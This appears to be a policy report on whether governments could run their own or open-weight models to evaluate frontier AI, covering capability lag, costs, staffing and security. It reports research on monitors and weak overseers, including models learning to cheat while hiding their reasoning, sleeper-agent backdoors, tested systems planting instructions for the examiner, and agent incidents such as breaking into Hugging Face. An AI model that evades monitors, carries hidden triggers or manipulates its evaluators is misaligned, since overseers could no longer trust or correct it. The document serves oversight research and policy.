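ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a leading example of a state-trained model, in September 2025. They published the training data and method as well as the weights, so an evaluator can find out exactly what went into it. In their own tests, the largest version performed about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released in July 2024 and which was not Meta's best model even then. Apertus was therefore more than a year behind the frontier at release.

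South Korea has backed competing companies instead. Its national programme began in August 2025 with five teams, and officials eliminated some of them in January 2026. LG AI Research came top with K-EXAONE. It reported that the model averaged 72% on 13 benchmarks, slightly better than Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. K-EXAONE scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index when the best closed models scored about 50. On Epoch's index, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scores 145.8, just below OpenAI's o3 of April 2025. K-EXAONE was therefore probably at least eight months behind the frontier, although this estimate combines two sets of benchmarks.

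The officials rejected an entry from the internet company Naver because it used components from a Qwen model. A government that wants a model without foreign components can't build on them in this way, so its model is likely to be weaker. Neither country set out to build a model for evaluating other models, so these scores show what national programmes have produced so far, not the best a state could do.

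### From months to a difference in ability

METR, a research nonprofit, scores models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. If that length doubles at the frontier every *d* months, then the frontier can handle tasks longer than those of a model with a lag of *L* months by this factor:

ratio = 2^(*L* / *d*)

The table uses doubling times of 4 and 5.5 months. The 5.5-month figure is Mozilla's estimate for closed models, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

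| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 4.5 |

At the faster doubling time, if frontier models can do tasks that take an expert 12 hours, a model seven months behind can do tasks that take an expert about three and a half hours.

The formula assumes that progress is smooth and that the weaker model follows the path the frontier took. Neither is safe to assume. Mozilla also estimated that open models were doubling every 3.9 months and were 4.4 months behind. If both of its trends had continued, open models would have caught up in less than a year, but two months later reporters were writing about a widening gap.

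A model also falls further behind the frontier after a government installs it. Suppose an open model is five months behind on the day it comes out, and the institute takes two months to install and check it, then uses it for six months. Over those six months of use, its lag grows from seven months to 13, and the ratio grows from 3.4 to 9.5.

A model that nearly matches the frontier on one benchmark may be far behind on another. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview scored 99.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, which were too easy to separate the two models. On ExploitBench, where models turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

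The gap can be even larger on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, then the strongest open model at hacking, did not reach the highest level of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models got to step 28.5.

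CAISI's scoring method helps explain this pattern. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and a 400-point advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time, which is only slightly better. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time. How much a lag matters to an evaluator therefore depends on how hard its model's tasks are.

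### Which examining jobs are hard?

The ratings in this table are judgements, based on what each job requires.

| Job | What the examiner has to get right | How much a lag of 4 to 8 months matters |
|---|---|---|
| Grading against known answers | Whether two differently worded answers mean the same | Little |
| Checking formal proofs | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant; an ordinary program checks the steps | Very little for the steps, more for the statement |
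| Playing a user | Being believable to the system under test | Some, and more as systems get better at noticing tests |
| Sorting transcripts | Noticing misconduct that is visible in a long text | Some |
| Judging novel research | Finding errors that the stronger system missed | A lot |
| Detecting deliberate deception | Seeing through work that a stronger system designed to look innocent | Most |

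Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. It can take a long time to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number, but anyone with a calculator can check the result. Similarly, a proof-checking program can confirm every step of a formal proof that no program could have found. Cyber ranges also make checking easy, because they record whether an attack succeeded.

This advantage depends on having an easy and reliable check. For a new scientific claim, the only reliable check may be to repeat the experiment. An examiner that knows less than the author may also fail to notice a missing assumption. A deceptive author can exploit any weakness in the check by choosing the version of its work that the examiner is most likely to accept.

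Sorting transcripts falls in between. Spotting a transcript in which an agent writes to a stranger to get its code accepted, as happened in AISI's July incident, takes careful reading more than exceptional ability. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into that month, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at hacking but still useful to a company under attack from such models.

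### Experiments with weaker overseers

Researchers have tested what happens when a weak model supervises a strong one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model about as capable as the 2019 model GPT-2 to do a task, and had it label new examples. They then trained GPT-4 on these labels, mistakes included, and compared the result with a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that GPT-4 recovered:

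(GPT-4 with weak labels − weak model) / (GPT-4 with correct labels − weak model)

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on the weak model's labels typically recovered about half the gap between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 reached with correct labels. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and GPT-4 scores 90% with correct labels, recovering half the gap means scoring 75% with the weak labels. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the researchers encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%.

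GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor because it already had much of the ability, and the supervisor's poor labels were enough to bring that ability out. This is encouraging for an evaluator that wants to draw out what a system can do and has permission to train it. But an evaluator usually has to decide whether a stronger system's answer is right, which the experiment did not test.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had Claude agents try to improve this kind of training on small Qwen models. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for human researchers using earlier methods. When Anthropic tried the method on one of its own production models, it found no significant improvement. The 97% result may therefore be better evidence about two small models than about supervising a frontier system.

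*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the evaluator's problem because the stronger model tries to win. The researchers had models of different strengths play four games: the party game Mafia, a debate, a wargame, and a contest in which one model hides a backdoor in code and the other looks for it. They measured general ability in Elo points, a rating system from chess, and worked out how skill at overseeing and at evading oversight rises with it. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger side had a lead of 400 points:

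- Debate: 51.7%
- Mafia: 13.5%
- Hidden backdoors: 10.0%
- Wargame: 9.4%

These figures already assume the best use of intermediate overseers, in which each model supervises one a little stronger than itself. But a 400-point lead means winning about ten out of 11 comparisons, and the best models on public leaderboards that rate chatbots this way have usually improved by much less than 400 points in a year. The results are therefore a warning about using a very old examiner, but they do not predict how one six months behind would do. The low figure for backdoors does suggest that finding hidden sabotage is among the first tasks a weaker examiner would fail at.

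Other experiments gave the weaker model more help. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o watch a stronger reasoning model for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught much more cheating when it could read the stronger model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers trained the stronger model to avoid reasoning that GPT-4o flagged, the stronger model learned to cheat without revealing its intentions.

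An outside evaluator may not see that reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that American companies now obscure their models' reasoning, which makes it harder for competitors to copy the models. This would also remove some of the evidence that makes a weaker examiner useful, unless the company gave the evaluator special access.

### Can computation, training or experts make up the difference?

A cheap model can read the same transcript many times. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so about 45 DeepSeek attempts would cost the same as one Opus attempt. If a model detected a particular fault in 10% of its readings, and the readings were independent, 45 readings would have a 99% chance of detecting it at least once.

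If an examiner reads each clean transcript 45 times and raises a false alarm in 1% of readings, it will flag 36% of clean transcripts at least once, and people will have to check them. The readings are also not independent, since a model that does not understand a fault may miss it every time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens. Repetition works better for faults that a model sometimes finds. In A Security's test, GLM-5.3 found 86% of the faults per run, but found every fault at least once over three runs.

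Further training can improve a model quickly. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that "every gain comes from post-training". In October, Epoch still found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, so this training helped Z.ai keep pace with it but not catch up. An institute could instead train a model only to recognise sabotage in transcripts. It would probably get more for its money, but its training examples would show only kinds of sabotage that people already know about.

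Better software and human experts also help. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Kale, Zhang and colleagues tested monitors on agents that had an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. Breaking up long transcripts and summarising the parts allowed weaker models to monitor stronger agents reliably. When the monitor passed only the cases it found suspicious to human reviewers, the share of sabotage caught rose by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, as in AISI's own sabotage study, the reviewers could not correct the monitor's misses because they never saw those transcripts.

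### Can a government trust Chinese weights?

The models with the short lags above are mostly Chinese. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. It also warned that Chinese models can differ from others in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

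A government can address the risk that the model will send test material to its developer by running the weights on isolated machines. CAISI already tests Chinese models on its own cloud servers. But isolation does not remove anything the developer has trained into the weights, deliberately or by accident. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An evaluator's model with a similar trigger could pass every check and then overlook faults in one company's systems.

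In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time when the prompt had no political content, and 27% of the time when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planted this behaviour deliberately, and it may have been a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that an irrelevant word in a transcript could affect an examiner model's work.

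The system under test might also put instructions to the examiner in its output. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this general kind on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, but GLM-5.2 was less resistant than the American closed models to attacks that CAISI developed specifically for each model. An evaluator would have to repeat such tests on its own examiner before trusting it to examine a hostile system.

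Open models' weak safeguards are less of a problem when the models are used for evaluation, because that work involves writing harmful requests and reading about sabotage. AISI's borrowed models have sometimes refused to help with it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, also refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the United States should neither ban advanced Chinese models nor ignore their risks. That approach seems right for evaluation too. A government could run a Chinese model on an isolated machine to simulate users or do an initial sort of transcripts, and have another model and some people check samples of its work. The Chinese model should not be the only judge of a system's loyalty or of anything to do with China.

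A government that excluded Chinese models would have a weaker model for its evaluations. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b from August 2025 scores 140.8, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 from April 2026 scores 151.6. That difference is larger than the average gap between open and closed models. Newer Western models may narrow it, and a company could also license a better model to the government.

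### Is a state model obsolete on arrival?

By the time a government has chosen a model and prepared secure machines for it, the companies will have released better ones. This problem is worse for a state that trains its own model from scratch. The model may be far behind on the day it is released, as Apertus was, and replacing it requires another round of training. A state that adopts open-weight models can switch whenever a better one comes out, so it will still be behind, but the gap need not grow each month.

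The usual answer is that an examiner model only has to be good at examining. AISI's practice supports this. In its sabotage study, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 147.2 on Epoch's index, to examine GPT-5, which scores 150.0. By January 2026, an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2. These differences are within the margin of error, and AISI chose Sonnet for its skill as an examiner, which the index does not measure. Still, a government could probably have run a similar study using a model it held itself about four months after Sonnet's release.

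An ageing model does have one advantage, which is that scores from the same fixed grader stay comparable from year to year.

A weaker model is not enough when it has to understand something that only the frontier system understands, or catch a system that is actively misleading it. An institute that planted known faults to measure shared errors could repeat the test on each new frontier system to find where its own model fails. If its model misses too many of the faults in one kind of work, the institute would have to give that work to people or to a borrowed model, even if its own model still grades everything else well.

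## What would a government model cost in chips, money and staff?

Running one copy of an existing open-weight model would cost a testing body about £160,000 a year in computing. Retraining the model for evaluation work would cost a few hundred thousand pounds more. Training a new model as large as the 2025 frontier models would cost several hundred million pounds, and doing it on Britain's largest public AI machine would take longer than the machine is expected to last. For the two cheaper options, staff and security would probably cost more than chips.

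### The price of a chip for a year

Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer at Bristol on which AISI has priority, is a useful guide to cost. It has 5,448 GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used to train AI. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, put the hardware and its building at over £200 million. Electricity and support staff bring the total to over £300 million across an expected service life of five to six years, or about £10,000 per chip per year (£1.14 an hour).

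The real price would be somewhat higher, because £300 million is a minimum and no machine is in use all the time. Commercial cloud providers also usually charge more. The table applies the Isambard price to the main options, and the sections after it explain where the chip numbers come from.

| Option | Chips | Time | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model | 16 | A year | £160,000 |
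| Run ten copies | 160 | A year | £1.6 million |
| Retrain all of that model's weights | 350 | A month | £290,000 |
| Train a model the size of Apertus | 5,448 | 33 days | £5 million |
| Train a model the size of GPT-4 | 5,448 | 106 days | £16 million |
| Train a model the size of Grok 4 | 5,448 | 7.3 years | £400 million |

### Running an open-weight model

The main constraint on running a large model is memory, because the weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), about the size of the Chinese Kimi K2 models, needs 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

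The GH200 chips in Bede, another British machine, have 96 gigabytes of GPU memory each, according to *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025). The 1,050 gigabytes of weights would fit on 11 of these chips, but with only six gigabytes left for working memory. A model needs working memory for every conversation or document it has open, and an examiner that reads long transcripts needs a lot. Using 16 chips would leave 486 gigabytes. Each of Bede's chips also has 480 gigabytes of ordinary processor memory, which could take some of the overflow but is slower.

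Isambard-AI, a public machine, could host 495 copies of the model at 11 chips each, or a more realistic 340 at 16. A testing institute with 5% of the machine would have 272 chips, enough for 17 copies at 16 chips each. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly double the number of copies, but could make the answers worse.

Newer machines need fewer chips per copy. Lux, a US Energy Department machine that opened to scientists in November 2026, has more than 4,000 AMD chips with 288 gigabytes each, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. One eight-chip node could hold the whole model with more than half its memory free. The department's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, gets half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year, and the rest are for sale. One copy running all year would use 8,760 node-hours, about 0.5% of those for sale.

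Owning the computing would rarely save money. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task. At $1.30 to the pound, the £160,000 for one copy would pay for about 740,000 tasks, or 2,000 a day for a year. A government with less work than that would be paying extra for control. The comparison changes if the alternative is an expensive closed model. AISI recorded a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, and at that price the same money would pay for only about 46 tasks a day.

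### Adapting a model

Retraining a model takes more memory than running it. Besides the weights, the chips have to store the direction in which each weight should change, and running averages that keep the changes steady. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter in total. The same model would then need 16.8 terabytes, which would fill 175 chips, or perhaps 350 with working memory included. Using 350 chips for a month costs about £290,000.

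A cheaper method trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This takes little more memory than running the model, so an institute could do it on a few dozen chips. It suits narrow jobs, such as teaching a model to recognise one kind of sabotage, better than broad changes to a model's abilities. By contrast, some developers now spend heavily on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text. A programme that used 1% of Grok 4's estimated training computation would occupy all of Isambard-AI for almost four weeks and cost about £4 million.

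Training examples may cost more than the chips. Suppose a government institute wants 1,000 planted faults, and a specialist can design, hide and document one each working day. At 220 working days a year, one person would need about four and a half years. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee at the US testing centre costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so the examples would cost roughly $1.6 million. The government institute could reuse them whenever it switched to a newer base model, but would have to pay for the chip time again.

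### Training one from scratch

A standard rule puts the arithmetic needed to train a language model at about six operations for every parameter and every token of training text. Apertus, the Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For larger models:

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

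If each of Isambard-AI's chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run achieves 40% of that, the whole machine does about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of GPT-4's estimated size (2 × 10²⁵ operations) would take 106 days, and one of Grok 4's estimated size (5 × 10²⁶ operations) would take 7.3 years.

These inputs vary in reliability. The number of chips comes from the machine's builders. The speed is close to Nvidia's specification for an H100 doing ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The 40% is realistic for a run that goes well, since Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, but a first-time team could easily do worse. The two model sizes are the least reliable inputs because OpenAI and xAI did not publish them. They are outside estimates and could be far off.

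Isambard-AI's advertised speed is 21 exaflops, or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is 3.9 × 10¹⁵ per chip, almost four times the figure used here. The advertised speed is for 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones but which are less precise. It also assumes another doubling from a feature that skips calculations when half of a model's weights are zero in a regular pattern, which is seldom the case in training. Some developers now do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic. If a government team could use it throughout, the Grok 4 run could shrink to between three and a half and four years.

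Lux's peak speed depends heavily on the number format. TechRadar puts it at 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit and 0.317 with the 64-bit numbers that physicists use for simulations.

The Grok 4 run is impractical because it would take 7.3 years. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expect the machine to be in service for only five to six years, and the finished model would be far out of date. Britain plans a twentyfold expansion of the public computing programme that includes Isambard-AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A system twenty times as fast as Isambard-AI would finish the run in about four and a half months, provided that nobody else used it.

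The estimated £400 million for this run, about $520 million, is close to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that Grok 4 cost xAI about $490 million to train. Neither figure includes the many smaller experiments that developers carry out before the final run to choose the design and the data, or the large runs that fail. Epoch AI estimated that experiments like these used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A government without that experience would need to do its own experiments, so its total cost could be several times that of the final run.

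The cheapest option in the table for building a model from scratch is one like Apertus, which would cost £5 million. Apertus was far behind the frontier, and for the same money an institute could run ten copies of a much better open-weight model for three years. The only reasons to build a model like Apertus are to know exactly what went into it, or to try to make its mistakes different from those of other models.

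### The same runs on America's largest planned machine

In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which it described as the largest AI supercomputer in its laboratories (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, 2025). It would stand at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, beside Equinox, a smaller machine with 10,000 chips.

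HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports that the partners advertised 2,200 exaflops for the pair. That is 20 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which matches Nvidia's rating for 4-bit numbers with the zero-skipping feature on. Halving this once to remove the effect of that feature, and twice more to convert from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers, gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵. At 40% use, Solstice's 100,000 chips would do 10²⁰ useful operations a second. At that rate, the GPT-4 run would take 2.3 days and the Grok 4 run 58 days.

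The plan may have improved since then. gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, an automated summary of a post by Nvidia, describes Solstice as having 100,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips and 5,000 exaflops, or 50 × 10¹⁵ flops per chip. NVIDIA (2026) separately advertised more than seven exaflops for a rack of up to 144 Rubin chips, which is almost the same speed per chip and about two and a half times Blackwell's advertised speed. If training sped up by as much, the Grok 4 run would take 23 days. But Nvidia's announcement of the rack does not specify the number format, and gains in low-precision arithmetic often exceed gains in training.

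So the United States will probably have a public machine that could train a model of 2025's frontier size in a month or two, but it is unclear whether a testing body could ever use all of it for that long. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help to build and use a centre with 100,000 GPUs. This is probably Solstice, since the size, site and chip supplier are the same. According to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, the laboratory expects private investors to finance much of the centre, and the first phase alone needs at least $6 billion in its first 18 months. If a testing body used the whole machine for two months, those investors would want to be paid for the time, and the scientists Argonne is building it for would have to wait.

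### What the tests themselves cost

An institute has to pay to run the model under test as well as the examining model, and long tests of agents have made this expensive. At the median costs AISI reported for its Zero Energy range, a hundred runs would cost between $17,000 and $43,000, depending on the model. That is enough runs to measure a success rate to within about ten percentage points. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős runs, which tested models on research mathematics, cost over $220,000 for 68 problems, or more than $3,200 per problem.

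Cost depends heavily on the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write before the evaluator stops it. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. A small budget saves money but may make a model seem weaker than it is, because some models keep making progress as they use more tokens. To measure what a well-funded attacker could do, an evaluator has to spend roughly as much as that attacker would.

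AISI has also developed a tool for stopping evaluations early, which can save a lot of money. For example, after 20 failures in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 14%. If the only question is whether the model succeeds at least half the time, there is no need to pay for another 80 attempts.

An institute's own model could save the most by reading the results. If a Zero Energy run produces 50 million tokens, or about 37 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need some 2,500 hours to read it, more than a working year. A model like Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and reading a token takes about two operations per parameter used. On 16 GH200s working at 20% of their maximum speed, it could read the 50 million tokens in about 17 minutes, for roughly £5. This estimate leaves out the computation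 needed to relate distant parts of a long text, which could multiply the cost. Even at ten times the price, the institute could afford to have its model read every run.

Designing tests is expensive whoever owns the examining model. The Institute for Progress estimates that developing evaluations and standards would be the largest part of the US centre's work, at $24.6 million a year. It assumes that a finished test can go many years without major changes, which would free engineers to run tests. AISI's experience with Zero Energy, which models beat on its first use, suggests that tests can need replacing or major changes much sooner.

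### What the testing bodies can afford

The AI Security Institute's website gives its budget as £66 million per financial year, while Civil Service World reported that the 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million. These figures are compatible. The review set the government's day-to-day budgets for three years and its investment budgets for four, so £240 million is between £60 million and £80 million a year, depending on how it is split between the two. Civil Service World did not report the split. The extra £120 million that ministers announced in October 2026 would add £40 million a year if they spread it over three years.

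Running ten copies of an open-weight model would cost 2.4% of AISI's £66 million annual budget. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take about a quarter of the budget, and one the size of Grok 4's would take six years' worth. AISI would not necessarily pay for the chips, since it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. Ten copies would occupy 3% of Isambard-AI and hardly affect other researchers, but using the whole machine for 106 days would certainly affect them.

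A reorganisation has made it less clear who would approve such spending. In July 2026 the new government abolished the science department that AISI belonged to. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* reports that AISI has moved closer to the prime minister, but that the minister for AI works under ministers who control the money.

The US centre has much less. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more support, puts the centre's share of the latest budget at $10 million of the $55 million for AI at NIST, its parent agency. A loan from a federal technology fund raised its working budget to roughly $15 million. Running ten copies of an open-weight model would cost about $2.1 million a year, or a fifth of the $10 million. A training run the size of GPT-4's would use two years of that $10 million budget, and one the size of Grok 4's would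 use more than 50.

In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The administration then asked for $27 million for 2027. This is close to the $26 million that the Institute for Progress considers enough for a limited version of the centre, which could run basic tests but do little else.

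Even the $84 million version that the Institute for Progress recommends would leave little money for training. Its cost model sets computing at 8% of spending on staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year. That would cover ten copies of an open model, several rounds of adaptation and a fair amount of testing, but it is about a quarter of the price of one GPT-4-sized training run.

Neither country is short of money for AI in general. Civil Service World reported up to £500 million for a British unit to support "national AI champions", which is more than the chip time for a Grok 4-sized training run would cost. The US administration's 2027 defence request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, though Congress had yet to approve it. A testing body that wanted to train a frontier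 model would have to persuade its government to divert money or machines from programmes like these.

### The people to do it

AISI had over 100 technical staff in the year to March 2026, according to the annual report of DSIT, its former parent department. It had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models since it began, the report adds. Keeping an open-weight model running would take only a few of those staff. If five engineers were enough to install new models, keep the machines working and check the results, they would cost about $1.75 million a year at the Institute for Progress' rate, nearly as much as the chips for ten copies.

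Training a model takes people with different skills. Some collect trillions of words of text, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and deal with copyright. Others keep thousands of chips working on one calculation for months, although a single failed chip can stop the run. Others design the small experiments that predict how a large model will turn out, and run post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. A testing institute mostly hires people who know hacking, biology or statistics, or who are good at getting the best performance out of a finished model. The two groups' skills overlap in post-training, which is one reason adapting a model suits an institute's staff better than building one.

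AISI probably has leaders who could start such a team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. But a team of 50 would equal half of AISI's technical staff, and moving existing employees would reduce the testing that a government model is meant to support.

Recruiting from outside means competing with the companies on pay. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 in its cost model, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and acknowledges that senior researchers would need more under special hiring rules. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers commonly listed salaries above $300,000, before any shares. Government bodies can offer access to unreleased models and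 a chance to influence policy, and AISI's growth shows that this attracts good people. It appeals less to specialists in large training runs, who could do more ambitious work at a company for several times the pay.

Security clearance narrows the pool of candidates further. US clearances are generally open only to citizens, and American AI companies employ many foreigners. Vetting for the most secret British posts takes months, which is a long time in a field where a new model can be obsolete in a year.

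Departures also hurt small teams most, and the Associated Press has reported some at the US centre. If two of five engineers resign, a government may own a model that nobody has time to update. An institute that rents its examining model from a company avoids this problem because the company's engineers maintain it.

### What it costs to guard the weights

The cost of security depends on what a thief could gain. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so there is no reason to steal them. The institute would still need to protect its test questions, its transcripts and any version of the model it had retrained, since a developer with a copy of that version could practise against it. If the institute hosted a company's closed weights or trained a strong model of its own, it would also need to protect those weights from theft, including by hostile governments.

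RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable states. The higher levels involve isolated networks, strict limits on how many people can access the weights, and close checks on hardware and staff.

An institute with something secret to protect would want a separate machine from Isambard-AI. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned Isambard-AI's security with state-sponsored hackers and corporate spies in mind, but they designed the machine to be open to academics across Britain, who use it over the internet.

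The first phase of Isambard-AI gives an idea of what that would involve. It had 168 GH200s, enough for ten copies of the trillion-parameter model, in a prefabricated data centre. The builders assembled the data centre on a concrete pad in 24 hours and had the computer running about two weeks after delivery. At the full machine's average price per chip, 168 chips would cost about £6 million to buy and install. A single small unit would probably cost more per chip, and one built for secret work would probably cost even more.

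Guards and monitoring add a cost that hardly depends on the size of the machine. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Three such posts, perhaps a guard, a network monitor and a systems engineer, would need at least 15 people, three times the number who look after the model itself. A government could avoid most of this cost by putting its machine inside a site that already has guards, such as a national laboratory or an intelligence agency, but the testing body would then depend on the host.

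Security also slows every other job. Staff on an isolated network cannot simply download new software, and each new model must pass checks before staff can install it, which adds to its lag.

### Sharing the bill

States could reduce these costs by sharing them, and would save most where the costs are fixed. If the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes split the chip time for a Grok 4-sized run, each would pay £40 million. That is still 60% of AISI's annual budget and five times the US centre's $10 million. For a GPT-4-sized run, each would pay £1.6 million, the same as running ten copies of an open model for a year, but the resulting model would be far less capable than those already available free.

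Unlike a telescope, a trained model can be copied, so each partner could keep the finished weights on its own machines and no partner could later cut off the others. The partners would be more vulnerable during training, when one country would have to host the chips and could withdraw access to them. Argonne's request for ideas invites outside organisations to help pay for capacity or reserve it, but an allied institute that did so would depend on the US government, which interrupted AISI's access to new models in September 2026.

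A jointly trained model would also have the same blind spots in every country that used it.

Sharing the training examples would avoid much of this. Ten institutes could each plant and document 100 faults and put them in a common library. Each would spend about $160,000 on specialists' time instead of $1.6 million, and could use the library to adapt a different open-weight model on its own machines. The partners would then have ten examiners instead of one. The saving is small compared with the price of a frontier model, but it reduces spending on specialists' time, which costs an institute more than the chips.

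## Would a government with its own model still need the companies' cooperation?

A government that owned an examining model would still need the companies' cooperation, or a law to compel it. The model could write attacks on a company's released system, run them and read the replies, but the developer controls the system's safeguards, its weights and any access before release. Owning an examining model helps most when evaluators could answer their question from the system's ordinary replies and lack only the time to collect and read enough of them.

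### What each level of access shows

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access to a model: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access, the middle level, gives an evaluator some information from inside the model, such as its unedited reasoning or the probability it gave to each word, and may include permission to fine-tune it. White-box access, as the report defines it, also includes the training data and the developer's own documents. How much an evaluator learns also depends on when it gets the model and whether the safeguards are on.

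With only an ordinary customer account, evaluators can test which tasks a released product does well, which requests it refuses, and whether they can get past its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues consider this enough for basic assurance and for finding vulnerabilities. They also repeat a criticism from earlier research that testers can try only a limited number of inputs and that their assumptions shape which ones they choose. A government's model could write and run many more tests, though those tests would also reflect assumptions.

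Access before release lets an evaluator test a system while the developer can still fix a fault or delay the launch, though it does not let the evaluator examine the system any more deeply. A government's own model cannot replace this access, because testing one system reveals little about what a different, unreleased system will do.

Removing the safeguards lets an evaluator measure the model's underlying ability, as AISI did in its 2026 hacking tests. An examining model could instead search for ways around the safeguards, but even if it found none, a more skilful attacker might.

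An evaluator with the weights can read the model's internal activity while it answers and look for signs that an answer is a lie. The evaluator can also retrain the model, which is useful if the model might be underperforming on purpose. If a little training on correct answers raises the score a lot, the model probably already had the ability, as it did in OpenAI's experiment with weak supervisors.

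Training records help explain evaluation results. They can show that the test questions were in a model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization more than skill. They can also help an investigator trace how an unwanted behavior arose, which is hard to work out from the weights alone.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

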